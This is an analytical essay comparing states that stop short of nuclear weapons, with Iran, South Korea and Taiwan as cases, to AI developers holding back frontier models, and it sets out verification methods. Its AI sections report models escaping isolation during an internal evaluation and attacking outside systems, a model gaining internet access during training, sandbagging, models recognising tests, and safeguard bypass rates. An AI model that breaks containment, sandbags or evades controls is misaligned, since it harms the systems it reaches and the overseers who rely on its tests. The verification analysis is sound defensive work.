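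In 2005 and 2006 the same two steps took about four months. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain activities and later imposed sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). This time they took nearly 15 months, and the sanctions had returned by another route before the referral. The council met on 27 October, but observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any further action (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

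In its next report, on 13 November, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Grossi also proposed gradual, technical steps to bring inspectors back. Iran, Russia and China answered in a joint statement that full inspections depended on an end to attacks and threats, and on credible assurances that neither would recur (*Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, from the Hezbollah-run broadcaster Al-Manar). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

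Iran has a reasonable complaint about the attacks, but its legal argument is weak. Nothing in its safeguards agreement makes inspections depend on a condemnation of the attacks. Grossi also points out that his inspectors kept working in Ukraine throughout the war, and says there is no technical reason to keep them away from the Iranian sites.

### What is known about the 440.9 kilograms

Inspectors should normally check uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month, but by December 2026 they had not seen Iran's 440.9 kg for almost 18 months. Iran has not said what happened to it.

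The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site. At 60 per cent enrichment, 200 kg would contain 4.8 significant quantities, and the other 240.9 kg would contain 5.8. Before the 2026 war, commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The uranium could be intact, buried, partly destroyed or somewhere else, and its containers are small enough to move by car.

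Much less remains of the equipment that could enrich the uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat). That is reassuring about the known plants, but before the first war Iran also told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors have never visited it or learned its exact location.

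The damage to the monitoring record may be permanent. DiCarlo (2026), in *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, told the Security Council in July that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge at all of Iran's declared facilities, including knowledge of the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows. The agency had judged that it could not restore that knowledge.

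### South Korea: a violation the board did not refer

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. While preparing its first declaration, the government disclosed that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the IAEA. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. Other scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982.

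The enriched uranium contained only about a millionth of a significant quantity, and the plutonium less than a ten-thousandth. But the experiments involved the two technologies that matter most for a bomb, and South Korea had earlier turned down a request to visit its laser facilities. In November 2004 the board expressed serious concern about the failure to report. It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign the experiments had continued and that South Korea was cooperating. It did not find South Korea non-compliant or refer the matter to the Security Council.

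Pierre Goldschmidt, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, later argued that the board should have found South Korea in non-compliance. The board can make such a finding and still be lenient. In the same year, it found that Libya's past weapons programme had broken the country's safeguards agreement, but it praised Libya's decision to disarm and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. Goldschmidt seems right on procedure, though a finding would have changed little in practice, since South Korea had already stopped the experiments and opened its laboratories. However, the board's leniency gave Iran a ready example of a double standard.

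### Taiwan: a promise that needed enforcing twice

Taiwan began secret work towards a weapon after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada that could produce enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, and built a small reprocessing laboratory. Taiwan had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors kept visiting after it lost its seat at the UN.

In September 1976, under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess used fuel. American officials were not satisfied, and in 1977 they made Taiwan shut the reactor down for a time and dismantle the laboratory. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for both its defence and its nuclear power industry.

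By 1987 Taiwan was building new hot cells in which it could have separated plutonium. Washington knew because Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was working for the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988 with evidence of the work. The Reagan administration then demanded that Taiwan close the reactor permanently, and Taiwan did so within months.

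The 1976 promise gave Washington a clear limit to enforce, but it was not enough by itself. An informant supplied the warning while the new plant was still unfinished.

### How the main commitments turned out

| Case | Promise | Checks | Outcome | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | No nuclear explosives | Each other's inspectors and the IAEA | Kept so far | Early openness between the two governments |
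| Japan | NPT; three non-nuclear principles; plutonium ceiling | Full IAEA safeguards | Kept so far | American protection and domestic opposition |
| South Korea | NPT | IAEA safeguards | Small undeclared experiments, later disclosed | American pressure and protection |
| Taiwan | NPT; no reprocessing | IAEA inspectors, American officials and an informant | Broken in part, then enforced | Dependence on the United States |
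| Israel | Not to introduce nuclear weapons | American visits by appointment | Widely believed to have weapons | Washington accepted a narrow reading |
| Pakistan | Enrichment below 5 per cent; no device | American intelligence | Broken; tests in 1998 | Washington put the Afghan war first |
| Iraq | NPT | IAEA inspections of declared sites | Secret weapons programme | War in 1991, then intrusive UN inspections |
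| North Korea | NPT; freeze at Yongbyon | IAEA inspectors at Yongbyon | Freeze held for eight years; first test in 2006 | Dispute over secret enrichment |
| Iran | NPT; JCPOA limits | The most detailed monitoring of any case here | Limits kept until 2019; no known weapon | American withdrawal, Iranian escalation and war |

Good checks did not guarantee a good outcome, as Iran shows. American officials had good intelligence on both Taiwan and Pakistan, and both needed American help. Washington held Taiwan to its promise, but it continued aid to Pakistan until 1990 because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

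### What statistical studies add

Nine cases chosen because they are well known cannot show how often stopping short works. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost Nuclear*, built a dataset to study the question more systematically. It covers more than 250 enrichment and reprocessing plants in some thirty countries from 1939 to 2012, and records details such as their size and years of operation. Researchers can use it to compare countries with and without such plants in each year. In an early test, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that states with these plants were less often the targets of military disputes.

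*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) is more sceptical than earlier work about the advantages of latency. Fuhrmann's book *Influence Without Arms* (2024) concludes that latency can strengthen deterrence and influence but can also provoke conflict and arms races.

These studies have trouble showing whether an enrichment plant itself changes a state's risk of being attacked. A state with dangerous neighbours is more likely both to want a plant and to be attacked, so a simple comparison could wrongly attribute the attacks to the plant. A rich state with a strong ally may build a plant and be safe because of the ally. Researchers can adjust for rivalries, wealth and alliances, but not for private fears or secret assurances. Japan and Iran can also look alike in the data, which record plants but not intentions.

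Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found a similar problem in judging sanctions. He studied countries from 1950 to 2000 and concluded that since the late 1970s American sanctions had rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way, but the threat of them had deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The countries that went ahead had the least to lose, so the sanctions actually imposed usually failed. Promises to stop short may be hard to judge for the same reason, since the easiest successes leave little trace and histories mostly cover the hard cases.

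The sample is also small. Of the 31 states that considered a weapon of their own, ten built one, and reclassifying two states would change that share by more than six percentage points. The statistics are a useful check on generalising from Iran, but they cannot predict what one government will do.

### Rival lessons from Iran

Supporters of the JCPOA say that verification worked until politics ended it, and the order of events supports them. Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years, including a year after the American withdrawal, and inspectors reported its breaches when they occurred. Access then shrank because Iran's government chose to restrict it, usually in response to sanctions, sabotage, rebukes or attacks.

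Critics reply that the mistake was to leave Iran so close to being able to build a weapon. It kept its centrifuges and engineers, and it reached 60 per cent enrichment 21 months after first breaching the caps. It had also never fully explained its undeclared sites. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in the American weekly The Jewish Press, argues that the stockpile and Iran's refusal to account for it led to the strikes.

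The critics are right that the limits were easy to reverse, but they have not shown that a stricter deal was available. Trump had demanded a permanent end to enrichment, but even after two military campaigns the United States was bargaining over a temporary halt. In May 2026 Trump said that 20 years would be enough (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*), and in June he suggested he would accept 15. A complete 15-year halt would be stricter than the JCPOA's caps, but the cap on enrichment level was also meant to last 15 years.

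Force had mixed results too. It wrecked the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which probably set back any large programme by years. But in early June 2025 governments knew roughly how much 60 per cent uranium Iran had and where it was, and they no longer do. Levite and Dalton propose a course between tolerance and attack, with greater liabilities and stricter transparency obligations for states near the threshold. Iran's case suggests such obligations would need to be backed by a penalty that governments were willing to apply early, while inspectors could still see the material.

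Other governments may conclude from the strikes that stopping short is unsafe. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is some precedent. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack turned an uncertain Iraqi effort into a determined secret weapons programme, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Levite and Dalton think that some states may now decide they need the weapon itself, while others may decide that approaching the threshold is too dangerous. Both are plausible, and it is too early to tell which will be more common.

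The strikes also made inspections look riskier to a state that fears attack. Iran's mission in Vienna claims that information from inspectors could help an enemy choose targets. The Jewish Press answers that transparency is the best protection, but Natanz and Fordow were under IAEA inspection when they were bombed. A government deciding whether to stop short of a weapon will want some assurance that it won't be attacked if it does. The June 2026 memorandum included a mutual pledge not to attack, and it lasted about two weeks.

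## What an AI developer holds when it does not release a model

A state that stops short of a nuclear weapon leaves part of the work undone, such as the last stage of enrichment or the warhead. An AI developer that keeps a dangerous model from the public has usually finished building it and promises only to limit who can use it. That promise is therefore closer to Israel's assurance that it would not "introduce" nuclear weapons than to the NPT's ban on manufacturing them. It leaves similar room for disagreement, in this case about what counts as "release".

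### From stored weights to published weights

A trained model is essentially its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The developer stores them as files, which do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages of a model's life. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are meant to be cut off from other computer systems. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available more broadly. A promise to withhold a model needs finer distinctions than these, because a developer can give outsiders different levels of access.

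| Stage | What the developer does | Would a promise "not to deploy" forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | Keeps the files and runs nothing | No |
| Testing | Runs the model in a sandbox to measure its abilities and behaviour | Not on the usual reading |
| Internal use | Lets employees use it for the company's work, including research on later models | Yes if "deploy" includes internal deployment, no if it means release |
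| Access for selected partners | Lets chosen organisations use it | Yes on most readings, unless the promise covers only general release |
| Public access with safeguards | Lets anyone use it, subject to refusals, filters and monitoring | Yes, though the developer may say it has held back the dangerous ability |
| Published weights | Lets anyone download the files and run them | Yes |

Internal use is the stage most likely to cause a dispute. OpenAI calls it "internal deployment", so an unqualified promise by OpenAI not to deploy a model would, in its own terms, rule out use by its employees, though many outsiders would take it to rule out only use by customers. Warnke and Rabin had a similar disagreement in 1968, and the aircraft sale was completed without either government having to give up its interpretation.

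A model in internal use takes its instructions from people inside the company, but it can also have access to systems outside it. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's employees can give such models access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

Publishing the weights is the only step a developer cannot take back. At every earlier stage, the developer still runs the model or controls access to it, and can switch it off. One reason OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for postponing a downloadable model in July 2025 was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI published the weights the following month.

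### Models that developers have held back

Developers were withholding models before the present concern about the practice. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers dismissed this as publicity. OpenAI then published larger versions in steps, ending with the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

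In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than its other Claude models and unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Amazon's cloud service offered it only as a "gated research preview", with priority for defensive cybersecurity (AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*). Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI). It had never before published one for a model it was not selling. It also assembled a consortium, Project Glasswing, to strengthen existing software against models with such abilities, and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

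Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the preview, to the public on 9 June, less than three months after the preview. It had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, for organisations that already had the preview. Export controls then interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for some American organisations after the US government approved.

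If Anthropic had promised in April not to release Mythos Preview to the public, it could plausibly claim to have kept the promise. If it had instead promised to withhold that level of ability, whether it had kept the promise would depend on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released the model that month but restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. The model is supposed to refuse such requests from everyone else. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one in twelve therefore got past the model's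 own refusals, although OpenAI also has separate filters and monitoring. Unlike a cap on a stockpile, this approach leaves the capability in a publicly available model and relies on safeguards to restrict its use.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026)). By November OpenAI was citing GPT-6.1 as an example of a model held back when the company needed more time, which sounds more like a delay than a cancellation. A developer that shelves a model does not have to delete it. It can keep the base model, the version from before the later stages of training, and build a successor from it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 (Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas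 demais para serem lançadas* (2026)).

Some unreleased models get much less attention because their developers never announced them as products. In August, Anthropic disclosed two successors to Mythos 5, calling them Model 1 and Model 2. It was already using Model 2, the more capable one, heavily inside the company to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

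By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both debating whether to hold back models in general. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and neither company has announced a general halt. Anthropic has introduced a six-week delay in developing new models, which it plans to keep until January and then review, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

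### What the developers' policies cover

The large developers publish policies that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so this rule covers a model that OpenAI never intends to release. Whether the High rule covers employees' use of an unreleased model depends on what "deploy" means.

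Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The words "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation, much as "a short period of time" was in the American definition of a Pakistani bomb.

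The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development before release. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. But OpenAI itself decided that the model had crossed the threshold and then that its safeguards were good enough. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result.

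OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A promise that refers to "our safety policy" would need to specify which document.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that can automate AI research. This threshold would make little sense if it ignored internal use, because developers do their research internally. Anthropic clarified the threshold's definition in April 2026, in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had updated the threshold again by the time of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Clarifying a threshold is reasonable while the science is immature, but anyone relying on it has to keep checking which version applies.

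The August report also describes a review that Anthropic conducts before it deploys a model internally. In a list that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that a separate Anthropic compliance framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Both can be true, because a company can review its internal use carefully without binding itself to do so.

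Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework originally focused on external launches. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. The extension does not cover every kind of dangerous ability.

Whether internal use should count depends partly on which danger the promise is meant to prevent. OpenAI distinguishes harm from malicious users from harm by a model that takes actions nobody authorised. Withholding a model from the public greatly reduces the first risk, though thieves and dishonest employees could still misuse it. It reduces the second much less, because a model can take unauthorised actions while the developer's own staff are using or testing it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment,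 where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic rates external use as "unlikely compared with internal usage" to be the cause. A promise not to release would leave most of that particular risk in place.

OpenAI has since proposed a requirement that would apply even before internal use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to document why training is safe before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Like a ban on developing nuclear weapons, this requirement would cover more of the danger but depend on evidence that is harder to interpret.

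### How a held model differs from stored uranium

A developer can start using an unreleased model on the day training ends, whereas Iran's enriched uranium sat unused in a tunnel. Anthropic's engineers used Model 2 to write software, and an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. According to Exame, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, tools for checking proofs by computer, said they had verified the proof.

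A developer that holds back a model gives up income from customers but keeps the model's help with its own research, which may include building a more capable successor. Anthropic has estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development work. The figure covers Claude in general, not only unreleased versions, and "leads" is Anthropic's own category. Even so, it suggests that a developer could keep a promise not to release a model and still advance at close to full speed. By contrast, a state that kept its promise to store its uranium under seal would get no closer to a bomb from that uranium.

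Nuclear accountancy can reveal a theft because the stolen material is no longer in the store. The same kind of check would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays where it was.

The files are also small for what they contain. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would occupy two terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could transmit it in about 27 minutes. The recipient would still need a substantial set of chips to run it. Developers can also encrypt copies, which makes them useless to a thief who does not have the key. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra lists encryption of checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, among the company's measures. Encryption does not limit what the developer itself does with the copies.

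It is also hard to destroy a model in a way that others can rely on. Diluting enriched uranium under inspection would have forced Iran to repeat most of the enrichment. A developer can delete a copy of a model in front of witnesses, but the witnesses cannot tell whether it has kept another.

Outsiders would also find it much harder to judge the danger of an unreleased model than that of a stock of uranium. Two laboratories that measure the same uranium should get nearly the same answer, but testers can only estimate a model's abilities. If the model passes a test, that shows only that it can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time.

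Testers can miss a rare ability by chance alone. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each independent attempt, the probability that n attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ. Fifty attempts would all fail about 60 per cent of the time, and testers would need about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Someone with the model and plenty of computing power could make thousands of attempts.

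More attempts do not help if the model performs worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic judged in its August report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. But it listed limitations of that assessment, including that such capabilities might be stronger than it believed, that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies commonly include an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate ability. It is harder for developers to know whether their tests achieve this.

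OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how such an estimate can change. In August OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by 1 September further tests had convinced it that the model had. Astra scored 100 per cent on one public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newly disclosed flaws. During that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

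Predicting how a model will behave is harder still. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI warns that a model which recognises a test may behave differently in real use. It might behave better when it thinks it is being watched, but in one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Test results can therefore be too favourable or too unfavourable, so a developer cannot correct them by adding a fixed safety margin.

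Unlike stored uranium, an unreleased AI model can also act outside its developer's controls without a person directing it to. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI states in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named played a key role alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model.

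A developer that had promised not to release that model would still have been keeping its promise during the attack. The same is true of a promise not to use the model internally, if "use" meant practical work and excluded testing. Of the stages in the table, only keeping the weights in storage without running the model would have prevented the incident, but a developer that never runs a model cannot learn whether it is dangerous.

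OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, which included stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI also tested Astra on tasks modelled on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but less than a month later OpenAI shelved Astra's successor for safety reasons.

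On 20 September another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training, despite the new isolation. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company now has a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system helps only after someone has noticed a problem, which took a week in July.

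Developers other than OpenAI have also been affected. SC Media reports that three of Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Tahiti Infos reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. The known consequences have been minor so far.

### What a held model and a nuclear option have in common

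The comparison still holds in several respects, most clearly in dual use. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or a criminal exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave defenders early access for this reason, much as governments have shared enrichment technology for power stations while trying to keep it out of weapons programmes. In both fields, a complete ban would also prevent legitimate use.

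The purpose of holding a model back can be as ambiguous as the purpose of an enrichment plant. A developer may keep a model internal because it fears misuse, because it lacks the chips to serve millions of customers, or because it wants to use the model to get ahead of its competitors. All three can be true at once, and outsiders can't tell them apart. William Foster's test of purpose would be at least as hard to apply to AI developers as it is under the NPT, since even a developer that wants to slow down has reason to use its best model for safety research.

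The option to release a model is itself valuable because it lets a developer respond quickly if a rival releases something similar. Holding a model back may also impress investors and governments, as GPT-2's critics suspected. Some people in the industry would make the arrangement permanent. They told Mills that companies could keep their most capable models internal and sell access through products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders would get some of the benefits, while the developer kept the models' full capabilities for itself.

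A developer with a finished model would be near the end of Levite and Dalton's scale, among states that store complete weapons in separate pieces. Giving customers access to the model may take days of technical work. Most of the time between finishing a model and releasing it goes into building safeguards and deciding whether they are good enough, and a developer that broke its promise not to release the model could skip both.

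## Checking that an AI model is being held back

To check that a developer is holding back a model, outsiders would need roughly what the IAEA needs to check a nuclear programme: a declaration, a way to count what is on it, a way to look for what is missing, and enough warning of a breach to act. Researchers have proposed many verification methods, but mostly for other kinds of promise. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten, which target either unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres. A developer that holds back a model has already trained it, so its promise concerns inference (the running of a trained model), and in particular who runs the model and for whom.

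Outsiders can notice a public release without an inspection, but other breaches are harder to see. The developer might give a few customers private access, let its staff use a model it had promised to keep idle, or lose control of a copy of the weights. A method that detects secret training runs may not detect any of these breaches.

### Declaring the model

A useful declaration would list every model above the agreed capability threshold, where the developer keeps copies, which chips may run them and who may use them. The developer could add a cryptographic hash of each model, a short string calculated from the model's file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an inspector could later confirm that a file was the declared one without having seen the weights beforehand. But the hash can't show that an altered copy came from the declared model.

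METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check on such a list. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR identified three recent unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October, and an older one from 2022. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is a poor measure of productivity, but it is good evidence that people were using the model.

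METR confirmed that Anthropic had unreleased models and that Anthropic employees worked with at least one of them. It did not try to show that the list of models was complete. Inspectors also had difficulty establishing that South Africa's first nuclear declaration was complete.

An evaluator also has to know that the model it tests is the one on the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

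### Counting chips and finding data centres

Specialised chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. They are expensive, inspectors can count them, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors should therefore be able to track new chips from the factory, much as the JCPOA let inspectors track centrifuge rotors.

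Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments granted access. Alternatively, servers in known places could send each chip a signal and use the delay before its reply to calculate the maximum distance to the chip. That would require new chips or an added processor, and it would fail if someone extracted the secret key that identifies the chip.

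Outsiders currently have only a rough inventory of AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified house only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips.

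Satellite images can help find undeclared sites, but only large ones. Size is usually measured against the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of the largest have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container.

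The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres from such features. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts is fairly unusual, but one of 100 kilowatts resembles that of millions of ordinary businesses.

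Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If a model being held back had a trillion weights at one byte each, they would take up one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the weights and 16 would leave some memory for running the model. Sixteen H100s are about a six-hundredth of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. The strictest of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor groups of 16 or more H100s, which is about the right threshold for detecting use of such a model, but inspectors would have no reliable way to find an undeclared group that small.

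Chip counts and images can therefore put an upper bound on the size of a secret training run or a public service. They show almost nothing about whether someone is running a single copy of a model that is being held back, and they cannot show which model a declared data centre is running.

### Logs and re-running a sample

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips have been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify the entries, and the developer shows that the chip-hours not covered by those entries are too few for a violation.

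A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verified 99 per cent of them, 72,000 would be left unverified. That is far too few for a large training run, but it is equivalent to 100 chips running all month, enough to run six copies of the one-terabyte model. Plutonium accounting at a large plant has the same weakness.

Inspectors could verify the entries by repeating some of the work. The developer would first record each job's code, inputs and results in a form it could not later change. Inspectors would then pick jobs at random, run them again on chips that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched. They would not need to repeat every job, because the developer would not know in advance which ones they would choose.

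The arithmetic is the same as for a model that rarely succeeds at a dangerous task. If 1 per cent of the jobs in a log break the rule, 300 random samples have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. It hardly matters whether the log contains a hundred thousand jobs or a hundred million. What matters is how common the violations are:

| Share of logged jobs that break the rule | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
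|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 30,000 |

Sampling should therefore work well for detecting a service that handles customers' requests every day, but it would almost always miss a single job that copied the weights.

These figures also assume that the log is complete and that inspectors recognise a breach when they see one. If the developer leaves forbidden jobs out of the log, sampling it will not find them, so inspectors also have to check that the log accounts for all the chip-hours. If inspectors recognise only half of the breaches they sample, the chance of catching one at the 1 per cent level falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

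Inspectors can confirm which model produced an answer by re-running the request, but it is harder to recognise a breach of a promise not to deploy that model. The computation is the same whether an employee or a customer sent the request, so inspectors would also need account records and a list of authorised users, which the developer controls.

Re-running is still only a proposal for verifying agreements. Only three of the eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include it, while seven include on-site inspectors. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary computing infrastructure "a tall order" because both sides must be confident that it won't leak the code and data that inspectors run on it.

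### Limiting what leaves a site

Scher and Thiergart think one of the most promising checks on training is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which could carry text answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. The restriction would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. It would not stop a developer from serving a held model to customers, because it is designed to leave enough capacity for that.

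The limit on connection speed has to keep a held model's weights from being copied out. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a connection of ten gigabits a second could carry it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A slower connection would take proportionally longer. The table also shows how many people could receive plain text at the same time, assuming 200 characters a second each.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | People who could receive text at once |
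|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 6.25 million |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 625 |

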